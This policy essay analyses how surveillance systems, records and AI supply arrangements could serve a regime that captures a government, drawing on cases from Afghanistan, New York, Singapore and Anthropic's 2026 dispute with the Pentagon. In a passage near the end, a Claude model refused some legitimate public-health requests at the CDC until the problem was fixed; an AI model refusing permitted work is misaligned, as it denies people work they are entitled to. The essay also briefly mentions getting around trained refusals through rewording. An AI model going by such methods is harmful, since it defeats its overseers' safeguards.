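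If the objection is right, only the time and cooperation the successor regime saves should count as extra harm. Suppose a regime lasts 20 years and would need four years to build its own system. By inheriting one, it gains four years of monitoring, not 20. If each year of monitoring does the same harm, *H* is a fifth of what it first seemed.

Inheriting a monitoring system saves a regime little time if it expects to rule for long, can buy the equipment and has obedient staff. In the Netherlands, the Germans collected data on people's Jewish grandparents within months. Two years after taking Kabul, the Taliban claimed to have more than 62,000 cameras, and they had relied little on inherited equipment. Other systems, such as a register of a whole population's addresses, take much longer to replace.

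Slowing a new regime's search for people by even a few months can matter a great deal if the delay comes at the start, because more of them can flee, hide or burn their papers. Almost half the killings of former officials and security personnel that UNAMA documented in Afghanistan over nearly two years came in the first few months.

The early months can also determine whether a takeover succeeds. After a coup, the new rulers may face strikes and mass protests before they have full control of the army or the civil service. An inherited monitoring system that finds the organizers in the first week could save the coup, while a system that takes three years to build would be too late to affect the outcome. If the coup would have failed without the inherited system, the extra harm includes everything the regime does afterwards, not just a few years of monitoring.

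Building a system also requires legislators to fund it, companies to supply it and technicians to make it work, and any of them can delay it or warn the public. Their ability to do so matters most when an elected government is removing checks gradually. A court that is still independent can stop a new database before it holds any data, whereas the order against the American tax exchange came after addresses had already been sent.

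Bostrom's argument for building early is hard to reconcile with the claim that a dictator could build the system anyway. If the system takes many years to build, a successor regime saves those years by inheriting it. A trustworthy government can usually wait safely if building takes only a few weeks. The two views could still be compatible if building took about six months, which would be too slow for a black ball that gives a few days' warning but fast enough for a dictator who expects to rule for decades.

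### Effects on the chance of capture

The model treats the chance of capture as fixed, but the monitoring system may change it. Monitoring may lower the chance by helping a government see which officers are meeting in secret and stop a coup. It may also raise the chance, because a president who can see which judges, journalists and legislators are talking to one another could more easily remove the checks on his power.

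According to the abstract of *State Capacity of Secret Surveillance*, more surveillance capacity helps a state respond to threats from its citizens, but it makes public pressure less able to stop a move towards authoritarian rule, even where civil society is thriving.

A small change in the chance of capture can matter more than the monitoring system a captured government would inherit. If monitoring raises the yearly chance of capture from 1% to 1.2%, the chance over 30 years rises from 26% to about 30%. If it lowers the yearly chance to 0.8%, the 30-year chance falls to about 21%. A capture that would not otherwise have happened brings all the harm of the new regime, including the harm it would do without any surveillance. If that total is ten times the harm that inherited monitoring adds, the rise from 26% to 30% adds more expected harm than the inheritance does.

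Whether monitoring makes government capture less or more likely probably depends on who controls the system and where the threat comes from. Monitoring is most likely to prevent a coup if the people who run it are independent of the plotters. Myanmar's police answered to a general before the coup, so their cameras would not have protected the elected government from the army. In the Soviet Union, the head of the KGB, the main security agency, helped lead the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, which failed within days. If the likelier threat is an elected leader who removes checks, a system under that leader's control will tend to make capture easier.

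### Monitoring for AI safety

Bostrom lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that could produce a black ball. Nielsen proposes "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possible way to control dangerous technology without giving up liberal values. The model gives very different results for two kinds of monitoring that a government might use against dangerous AI.

A government could track the large computing clusters that companies use to train the most powerful AI models. It would need to know who owns the chips, where they are and perhaps how much computation they do. These records cover companies and buildings, so they would be of little use to a regime looking for dissidents. Inspectors might still see trade secrets. Garfinkel suggests that privacy-preserving methods could help countries check arms agreements without exposing sensitive information, and they might also help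 protect trade secrets in these inspections.

Cluster tracking could, however, affect the chance of capture. A list of every large cluster, combined with the power to shut any of them down, would help a leader deny advanced AI to rivals while keeping it for himself. Davidson and colleagues describe this kind of exclusive access as one route to seizing power. A register that only records the clusters, without any power to shut them down, is much less dangerous in this respect.

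Screening what people type into chatbots carries a much larger risk for individuals. A program that looks for people planning a biological attack has to examine the conversations of a great many people who are not, including conversations about their health, marriages and politics. A later government could keep the program and instruct it to report anyone who asks how to organize a strike.

*Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) urges AI researchers to make privacy the default. If a chatbot ran entirely on the user's own device and kept no central record, a successor regime would have no stream of conversations to screen, but a trustworthy government would also be unable to spot the rare user planning an attack. A company that screens only for a narrow set of weapons questions, and keeps only the conversations it flags, would leave a successor regime fewer old conversations,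 but the regime could still order it to screen for other things.

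## Data minimization and the destruction of records

A government that monitors people can limit what a successor regime finds by not collecting some information, deleting records on a schedule, or destroying them when a takeover looks close. New York City tried both deleting one kind of document on a schedule and not keeping it at all, and a lawsuit showed that scheduled deletion is much easier to stop.

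### New York's identity card

In July 2014 Mayor Bill de Blasio signed the law that created IDNYC, an identity card for any city resident over 14, regardless of immigration status. Applicants had to prove who they were and where they lived, and many used a foreign passport. The city added perks such as free museum admission so that citizens would want the card too and carrying one would not mark a person as an undocumented immigrant. But a file of passport copies could help someone identify the immigrants.

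The bill's first draft said the city "shall not retain originals or copies" of these documents, and the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, praised the city council for including that rule. Most American cities with such cards had the same rule. City Limits, a local news site, reports that New Haven, which issued the first such card in 2007, and San Francisco had run their programmes for years without keeping copies.

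New York's police wanted the copies so they could investigate fraud. According to testimony in *In the matter of Ronald Castorina, Jr. and Nicole Malliotakis* (New York Supreme Court, Richmond County), they first asked the city to keep everything, and negotiations reduced this to two years. Immigrant groups could not easily refuse, because the card would be of little use in a street stop if officers did not accept it. Betsy Plum of the New York Immigration Coalition recalled City Hall telling them, "This is the only way it's going to happen." Most of the groups voted to go ahead. The NYCLU withdrew its support, objecting that police and federal agencies could get the documents without showing probable cause, the standard for a search warrant.

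The final law required the agency running the programme to decide by 31 December 2016 whether it still needed the copies. If it decided that it didn't, or made no decision, the city had to destroy them. The deadline fell three weeks before the next president would take office. Carlos Menchaca, a council member who co-sponsored the law, said the clause was there "in case a Tea Party Republican comes into office" and demanded the data (quoted in Siegel, 2016, *State Lawmakers Seek to Stop New York City From Destroying ID Records*). This is a rare case of lawmakers writing a deletion rule with a hostile successor in mind, although an ordinary change of president is not capture.

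Donald Trump won the election that November. On 5 December two Republican members of the state assembly, Ronald Castorina and Nicole Malliotakis, sued to save the documents, and Judge Philip Minardo temporarily barred the city from destroying them. Two days later the city decided it no longer needed the copies and stopped keeping them for new applications.

Castorina and Malliotakis argued that the state's freedom of information law protected the documents, and that without them the police could not trace a terrorist or fraudster who had opened a bank account with the card. The police had first asked the city to keep all the copies. But John Miller, the department's head of counterterrorism, testified for the city that "anything that lives on a server can and will be breached," and he considered keeping the copies a greater security risk than deleting them.

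In April 2017 Minardo ruled for the city. He held that the freedom of information law lets people request existing records but does not require an agency to keep them. He left the ban on destroying the records in place until 17 April so that the two could appeal. On 13 April they filed another suit, in Manhattan, over the city's refusal to give them the documents. The city therefore still had the copies in May, according to *IDNYC Data Not Shredded Yet as New Lawsuit Keeps Personal Info* (Rizzi, 2017).

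Bannon (2019) rejected the Manhattan suit, *Matter of Castorina v New York City Human Resources Admin*, on 31 July 2019. According to the ruling, there were 886,491 scanned documents, 42% of them machine-readable foreign passports. Producing them with the personal details blacked out would have taken more than 66,000 hours and left a stack of nearly blank paper about 700 feet tall. The copies had apparently been kept more than two and a half years past the deadline, mostly under the president whose election had prompted the purge. Neither ruling mentions a federal demand for the whole collection, so the delay may have done no harm.

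Grench (2026), in *Mamdani Promised to Protect Immigrant Data. Will it Be Enough?*, treats the shredding as done but gives no date. Grench describes the city as shredding "applications", but officials had said they would destroy only the supporting documents. "We are keeping name, address, signature, photo," the commissioner for immigrant affairs testified, according to Newsday. By September 2025 the programme had 1.87 million cardholders, about a quarter of eligible New Yorkers, according to NYC HRA's *New York City Identity Card Program Quarterly Report* (2025). Software compares each new applicant's photograph with those of earlier applicants.

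The purge would therefore make it much harder to identify likely noncitizens, but barely harder to find a particular cardholder at home. The rule for new applications worked better than the destruction clause because it took effect at once and stopped the city from making copies that a court could order it to preserve.

### Information that nobody recorded

Chicago's identity card, the City Key, left different records depending on how people applied. When people apply in person, the city returns their documents and keeps no online record of them. The city also offered a more convenient online application, which did create records, and ICE subpoenaed the city for information about applicants. WTTW News' *Chicago to Stop Accepting Online Applications for Municipal IDs After ICE Subpoena* reports that the city refused to comply and closed the online option.

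A court may not uphold a refusal like Chicago's. New York's current mayor, Zohran Mamdani, campaigned on protecting immigrants' data. But in November 2026 a judge ordered his administration to comply with a federal subpoena for information about residents of a Bronx homeless shelter, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026). In 2017, PBS quoted the advice that "ICE can't get data that you don't keep," which was meant for other cities planning identity cards.

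Some Afghans minimized their own data. A former deputy commander in the armed forces told Human Rights Watch that he registered for the national identity card as a farmer because "for years we knew the Taliban could get its hands on those records". Five of the six judges in the same investigation did not say they were judges. Aziz Rafiee, who ran a civil society group, had listed himself as a student on the older paper card, although he was an engineer.

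These people judged the risk of capture better than the foreign donors who paid for the register. But a false entry protects someone only if no other record contradicts it. The Supreme Court payroll listed the judges' real occupation, and anyone with access to both systems could have matched their fingerprints. False entries also make a register less useful to an honest government that wants to know, for instance, how many engineers the country has.

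### How much a retention period changes

Suppose a network of licence plate readers makes a million records a day. If officials delete each record after 30 days, a successor regime finds 30 million. If they keep the records for five years, the regime finds about 1.8 billion, about 60 times as many.

Deleting older readings reduces the danger by less than it reduces the number of records. Police who want to arrest someone tomorrow can locate most drivers from a month of readings. Older readings can show who parked near a rally two years ago, or who used to visit a lawyer who is now in prison. A short retention period mainly prevents these searches of people's past movements.

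A deletion rule also stops working once the regime changes it, which may take an administrator only a few minutes. The table shows what happens if someone switches deletion off on the day of the takeover.

| Retention period before the takeover | Records on the first day | Records a year later | Share from before the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 million | 366 million | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 30 million | 395 million | 8% |
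| Five years | 1.8 billion | 2.2 billion | 83% |

Data minimization limits the past readings that a later regime inherits, but it doesn't stop the regime from collecting new ones. A regime that inherited 30 days of readings and kept all new ones would need a little less than five years to accumulate as many as it would have inherited under a five-year retention period.

Destroying old records is still quite useful, because people cannot change what they did before the government was captured. A driver who knows that a junta controls the cameras can leave her car at home, but she could not have known to do so when she drove to a lawful demonstration three years earlier.

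### Destroying records in an emergency

To protect records in a crisis, someone has to see the danger in time, have access, and be willing to act. The leaders of Denmark's Jewish community met all three conditions in 1943. Tammes writes that on 31 August three men stole some of the community's papers from the law office of its chairman, Henriques. By 8 September the leaders had moved the old papers to the regional archive and the current ones to the national archive. German soldiers raided the community's offices on 17 September, too late to find much.

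The theft warned the Danes, and they acted within eight days. They moved the papers instead of burning them, so a false alarm would have done little harm. The escape to Sweden also depended on the leak of the German plan.

In the Netherlands, the resistance attacked the registries much later. On 27 March 1943, a group of its members, some dressed as policemen, entered Amsterdam's population registry, drugged the guards and set the cards on fire with explosives. Sympathetic firemen were slow to arrive and then used far more water than they needed. Even so, only about 15% of the cards were lost, by the usual estimate. The Germans caught most of the group and executed twelve men.

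In April 1944 British aircraft bombed Kleykamp, the building in The Hague that housed the central registry, killing about 60 people. Tammes reports that the raid destroyed most of the original forms from the 1941 registration of Jews. But in 1941 the Germans had made employees of the Jewish Council retype the details for the agency that later organized the deportations. By the time of the raid, the Germans had deported most of the Jews they would take from the country.

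Both attacks came too late to stop the deportations. They probably did more for people in hiding, because a missing file might have burned and so no longer proved that an identity was forged. Destroying the same cards in May 1940, as German troops crossed the border, would have done far more. But a Dutch official would then have had to burn the records his country used for taxes, schools and rationing because of something the Germans had not yet done.

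The Afghan army and police payroll servers were reportedly removed a week before Kabul fell, which would be the best-timed of these cases. But Human Rights Watch also cites a former Afghan official who told a journalist that the Taliban did have access. Nobody seems to have removed the intelligence service's equipment, which another former official said "was left behind in the rush to exit."

If the removal did happen, it carried a serious risk, because soldiers were still fighting and an army that cannot run its payroll may collapse sooner. Officials who wipe a system on a false alarm also have to answer for it, so most will wait, and some will wait too long. Local law can stop others from deleting records, as Telenor argued in Myanmar.

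Destroying public records may also be a crime, and when an elected government captures the system gradually, there is no obvious day to take that risk. New York's lawmakers tried to solve this problem by setting a date for the destruction in advance, but a judge suspended the plan within hours of the lawsuit.

### What deletion leaves behind

A regime can often replace a missing list by ordering people to supply the information. In Athens, Italian forces destroyed the lists of Jewish residents as they withdrew in 1943. The Germans told the Jewish community to write a new list, but Rabbi Elia Barzilai and the community's board refused. The German general Jürgen Stroop then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue and report there regularly. The Germans deported Jews from Athens in March 1944 (Tammes). Destroying the lists gave some people a few more months, which helped only those who used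 the time to hide or escape.

A deletion rule that binds only the government doesn't cover copies that companies may also hold. *Courts Blocked ICE From Accessing Immigrants' Tax Records* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that after courts restricted ICE's access to tax records, the agency turned to ThunderCat Technology under a $10 million contract. ThunderCat is a data broker, a company that gathers personal information from many sources and sells it. The Migration Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, describes immigration authorities using commercial databases alongside the government's own. A city therefore gains little by deleting its residents' addresses if a broker will sell the same addresses to any buyer.

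Backups can make the true retention period longer than the official one. Most organizations back up their databases regularly, and deleting a record from the working system does not remove it from existing backups. If a city deletes plate readings after 30 days but keeps each backup for 90, a reading can survive for 120 days. At a million readings a day, a successor regime could recover 120 million readings instead of 30 million. One remedy is to encrypt each day's records with a separate key and destroy the key on schedule, which makes every backup of that day's records unreadable unless someone has copied the key.

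Officials can also infer some of the missing information. New York no longer has the passport copies, but a model could use the names, addresses and photographs that remain to estimate who was born abroad. It would make many mistakes, especially about citizens with foreign parents.

Missing information can identify people. After the Iron Guard, a fascist movement, took power in Romania in 1940, Christians in Bucharest and elsewhere marked their houses with a "C" or a cross to show that no Jews lived there, which made unmarked houses stand out. Similarly, if a register has an optional question about religion and only members of one frightened minority leave it blank, the blanks identify them. Omitting the question from everyone's form avoids this.

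A model trained on records can also outlast them. Suppose an agency trains a model on the files of 100,000 party members to recognize similar people, then deletes the files. The model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, still contain patterns from the files, so a successor regime could use the model to score the whole population for similarity to party members. The regime could not simply print out the old membership list, although language models sometimes memorize passages of their training text and can reproduce them.

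The surest remedy is to delete the model and train a new one without the data. Regulators have occasionally required at least the deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models developed with its users' photographs. Researchers are also working on "machine unlearning" methods to remove the influence of particular records without starting over, but it is hard to prove that nothing is left. A privacy law that covers only databases will not apply to the copy of the data held in a model.

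### The cost to honest uses

Deletion can harm investigations. Edward Mullins, a police sergeant and union president who testified against New York's purge, said that applicants' documents could help officers trace a suspect through old addresses and relatives. He was surely right in some cases. If detectives first identify a murder suspect six weeks after the killing, a 30-day limit on keeping license plate readings will already have erased the record of the suspect's trips that day. An agency can reduce this harm by keeping records relevant to open cases and deleting the rest, provided it does not define cases so broadly that they cover everyone.

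Data minimization seems to have let little fraud go undetected in New York's card programme. Rizzi reports that by early 2017 the city had investigated 102 suspected cases among more than 900,000 applications and confirmed four. Miller testified that none of 21 thwarted terrorist plots against the city had involved a cardholder. The programme has since continued to catch people who apply under a false name, mainly by comparing photographs. NYC HRA counted four such attempts in the third quarter of 2025 and 688 cases of suspected fraud since 2015.

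But this check works only because the city keeps everyone's photograph. The city could give up the passport copies with little loss because investigators rarely needed them. The face database is more useful than the copies, both for detecting fraud and for a regime looking for somebody in a crowd. Minimization is easy when the dangerous data are useless, but the choice about the photographs was harder, and New York kept them.

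Deletion can also destroy evidence of official wrongdoing, like that preserved in the Stasi's files and in the memos that showed the Census Bureau had disclosed names in 1943. An official who has misused a database has a personal reason to favour a short retention period, and can defend it on privacy grounds.

One compromise is to delete the data on schedule but keep the search log, which records who looked up whom, when and why. The log takes up little space, and long after the data is gone it can still expose an officer who searched for a former girlfriend. But it also lists people the police were once interested in, and a successor regime might want to use that list. Removing the names of the people searched for would protect them, but then nobody could tell the former girlfriend that the officer had looked her up.

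## Decentralization, split keys and companies that refuse

A government cannot delete records it still needs, such as tax files and address registers. Decentralization is supposed to make such records harder for a successor regime to use, but people use the word for very different designs. A state can have each city or agency store only its own files. It can keep one database and divide control over it, for example by giving several bodies parts of an encryption key. Or it can leave the data on people's own phones and never collect most of it.

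These designs fail in different ways. Suppose a regime takes over 60 of a country's 100 city offices. If each office stores its own residents' files and the cities are the same size, the regime has 60% of the files. If each office instead holds one part of a key, and opening the database takes 61 parts, the regime can't read any of the files.

### Contact tracing on people's phones

In spring 2020, health authorities wanted phones to record who had been near whom so they could warn people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. The same record could show who had attended a political meeting.

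Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, announced a joint design that April. Each phone creates a random key every day and uses it to compute short identifiers, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth and changes every 10 to 20 minutes. Phones nearby store the identifiers they receive for two weeks. If a user tests positive and agrees to report it, her phone uploads its recent daily keys to a server. Everyone else's phone downloads those keys, recomputes the identifiers and warns its owner if any match the ones it has stored. Because the matching happens on the phones, the server has no record of whom the infected person met.

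Singapore had launched its own app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. The app also kept the log of encounters on the phone at first, but the health ministry's server issued the identifiers and could link each one to a phone number. Once a user uploaded her log, officials could see which other users she had been near.

Singapore's ministers promised to use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, after more than three quarters of residents had joined, the government told parliament that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations under a general power in the Criminal Procedure Code. Police had already done so in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the project, said he had not thought of that law when he made the promise. In February parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and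 kidnapping.

Singapore's government had not changed hands, and its police were using a power that existed before the app. The new limits were also fairly narrow. But a later government could have quickly repealed them and kept the central key.

Under the Apple and Google design, police who seized one phone would find random numbers with no names attached, so they could not use it to list the owner's contacts. But if they seized many phones and managed to extract the stored identifiers, they could check which of the owners had met in the past two weeks. With the phones of 40 suspected activists, for example, they could check all 780 pairs.

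Because of this protection, health officials could not use the system to see where infections were clustering or to telephone people who ignored a warning. Britain and France both preferred central designs for such reasons, but Apple and Google had a large say in what elected governments could build. Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background, and it did not lift the restriction when France asked. Britain's central app failed to detect most iPhones in trials, and the government abandoned it in June 2020.

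The design also depends on Apple and Google continuing to supply software that works as promised. A government able to compel either company could order an update that sent each phone's log to a server, and most users would never notice.

Few kinds of monitoring can leave the data with the people being monitored. People ran contact-tracing apps because they wanted the warnings, but a bank robber will not keep a record of his movements for the police. A street camera cannot store its footage with the people it films.

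### Splitting a key among five holders

If a state has to keep sensitive data centrally, it can encrypt the data, but whoever holds the key then controls the database. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, splits the key among several holders so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². It gives each holder one of the points (1, 12), (2, 21), (3, 34), (4, 51) and (5, 72) on the curve, then erases the curve.

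Any three points determine a curve of this kind, and the key is the curve's height at *x* = 0. The first three holders can compute it as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders cannot, because many such curves pass through both of their points, each with a different height at *x* = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

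Now suppose someone puts pressure on all five holders, and each gives in with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that at least three give in is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163,

or about 16%. A single official with the whole key would give in 30% of the time.

A higher threshold makes the key harder to extort but also harder to use legitimately. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance, again independent for each holder, that the holder is unreachable, has lost the share or wrongly refuses.

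| Holders who must cooperate | Chance that pressure exposes the key | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 41% |

The middle column is valid only if the holders are independent. If one authority can coerce all five together, so that either all of them give in or none does, the chance of exposure is 30% whatever the threshold, the same as with an unsplit key.

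After a capture, a 30% chance of giving in is probably too optimistic for any holder inside the country. Suppose a regime can always force holders at home to give in, while each holder abroad gives in 5% of the time. If three of the five live at home, the regime can get the key. If only two do, it needs at least one of the three abroad to give in, which happens about 14% of the time. The holders therefore have to live in different places and answer to different legal systems, with fewer than the threshold number in any one country, including foreign ones. Otherwise, a single country could open the database by itself.

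The Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s, lacked independent key holders. The government planned to split each chip's key between two agencies, so that officials would need both parts to decrypt a conversation. But one agency was in the Commerce Department and the other in the Treasury, and both departments answered to the president.

Holders can also release data without being threatened. Luca, a German app that registered restaurant guests during the pandemic, encrypted their details so that the restaurant and the local health office had to act together to read them. In late 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted to find witnesses. The health office requested the guest data as if there had been an infection. The restaurant could have refused, but it had no way to tell that the request was false.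 It released the data, and the police got the details of 21 people. Prosecutors later admitted that they had no legal basis and apologized.

Splitting a key can also lock out legitimate users. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for people who design such schemes, had to rerun its leadership election. It had divided the key for counting the votes among three trustees and required all three parts, but one trustee lost his. The association now requires only two parts.

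Police searching for a kidnapped child cannot wait for a keyholder in another time zone to wake up. Governments will probably want an emergency key, which a successor regime would inherit. Split keys therefore work better for archives that officials rarely open than for a database that police search every few minutes, which has to stay unlocked to be useful. They also protect only data that is already encrypted, and the regime can have its cameras record new footage without encryption.

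### Records held in many offices

The Dutch population register was decentralized when the Germans used it. The occupiers did not have to seize the records from each town hall by force, because each municipality sent its own list of Jewish residents when asked. Mayors and clerks worked under the same ministry and rules, and they were used to answering requests from higher authorities.

Dispersal would have worked better if many municipalities had refused, but each refusal would have protected only that town's residents. If one town in ten had refused and all towns were the same size, the Germans would still have had 90% of the addresses. Unlike the shares of a split key, scattered records are useful even to someone who holds only a few of them.

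Flock's licence plate network was the most fragmented of the six AI systems that Sania and colleagues compared. It covers more than 6,000 cities, and its private customers own the data their cameras collect but get no legal or ethical training. It is unclear how responsibility is divided among the company, the police and the customers. Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system, and privacy practices vary among customers.

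The researchers also found the network hard to dismantle, because no central body can decide to end it. Each new customer makes the network more useful to the others, so a city that leaves loses a lot but barely reduces what the others can see. Fewer people can veto the misuse of a national system, but a legislature could close it with one vote. Amsterdam's officials could drop SlimmeCheck because they had authority over it.

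This is strong evidence that scattered ownership can weaken oversight. It is weaker evidence against scattered data, because the search tool is largely shared, and an officer with access to Flock can search thousands of other departments' cameras with one query. If each department kept its readings on its own computers and a person had to approve every outside request, a nationwide search would take thousands of approvals. The Dutch case suggests that most departments might approve the requests anyway, but this would at least take time, and some of the people asked might talk to a reporter.

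### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Private suppliers can also act as a check, since a government that cannot build its own AI models must get them from companies that may refuse or set conditions. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried this in 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the agreed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

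Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The first argument has some force, because immigration authorities can already buy from data brokers much of the data that courts have stopped them from getting elsewhere. An agency that used a model to combine millions of lawfully bought records could come close to mass surveillance without breaking the law.

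On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department formalized the designation a few days later.

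Congress had created that label in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems. The label covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had also used a separate law from 2018.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders; designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
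| Early ruling | 26 March: judge temporarily blocked them | 8 April: court left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October; no decision by mid-November |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a chance to respond. The government had argued that Anthropic might have a back door into its models, but Lin found no evidence of one. She also noted that the day after the formal designation, a senior official had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

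The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September the majority held that the department had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about its restrictions is a supply chain risk under the law.

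The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

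### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belonged to the president and the American people rather than to "unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable a model or change its behaviour during an operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit.

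Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a policy group, makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks the August ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

The democratic part of this argument is strong. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company allowed to forbid surveillance could later forbid something the public badly wants. A country that relies on suppliers to restrain its army also gives those suppliers considerable power. Davidson and colleagues, who warn about AI-enabled coups, include company leaders among the people who might seize power.

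The factual part is weaker. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The company can't change the model, switch it off or see what officials type. Its contract limited surveillance, but the company had no technical means of enforcing that limit or checking whether officials kept to it. The record also contained no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in military decisions beyond its usage limits.

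The risk of capture also changes what a contract allowing "all lawful uses" permits. Under a government that respects courts and legislatures, the phrase sets limits most people would want, but a successor regime can rewrite the law and demand the same contract. Myanmar's junta suspended the warrant requirement within two weeks of taking power. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security has a similar weakness. It bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, but officials can authorize surveillance and lawmakers can legalize it.

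A contract that names the forbidden use does not change when the law does. But it lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, and a company can change its mind or be sold. For example, a firm with links to the army acquired a majority stake in Telenor's phone network in Myanmar.

### When other suppliers exist

The Pentagon could still get AI from other companies after Anthropic refused. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Michael said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, MeriTalk reported.

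By 10 September Michael put the figure for classified work at about 90%. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that military users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it. Neither court could have prevented the replacement. Lin held that the department was free to choose its suppliers, and objected only to how it had punished Anthropic.

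A regime needs several holders to give in before it can use a split key, but it needs only one of several competing suppliers to agree. If eight companies could each do the job and each had a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all eight would refuse about 0.4% of the time. Even if each had a 90% chance of refusing, the regime would find a willing supplier 57% of the time.

In June 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, but specialist companies such as Clearview AI kept selling it. A government can also run an AI model without any supplier's agreement if the developer has published it for anyone to download.

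Refusal did cause some delay, however. More than six months after Trump's order, the US government still had a tenth of its classified work to move, even though it was rich and had eight willing suppliers. But it kept using Claude during the changeover, so the delay deprived it of nothing. A regime that seizes power would likewise keep whatever models were already on its servers. Lin found that a deployed Claude model does not degrade or change by itself, and that an update requires a whole new model. A company that refuses to work for a junta can therefore withhold only the models it has not yet delivered.

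Suppliers have had even less room to intervene since June. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the same presidential memorandum bars them from disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems the military depends on unless the government approves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the quick adoption of several rival models as a hedge against any single company becoming a choke point. Both rules make sense for an army that might otherwise lose its software in battle. They also mean that if a captured government turned these systems on its own citizens, no supplier would have the right to switch them off, and losing any one supplier would matter less to the government.

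Limits trained into a model may last longer than limits set by a contract. A model that refused to compile lists of protesters would keep refusing after a coup, at least until someone retrained it or found a wording that got around the refusal. But trained refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from public health staff who were doing their jobs, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

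The clearest effect of Anthropic's refusal was to make the disagreement public. Legislators and voters can now read in court records that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use and why Anthropic refused. Congress could turn the ban on mass surveillance into a law that binds all eight suppliers and the department. Such a law would do far more than one company's contract while the courts and legislature still function, but after a capture the new rulers could repeal it.

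## Sunset clauses on surveillance powers

A surveillance power with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters win a majority to renew it by each deadline, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until lawmakers repeal it. Critics can use the deadline to bargain, since supporters may accept new limits in return for votes.

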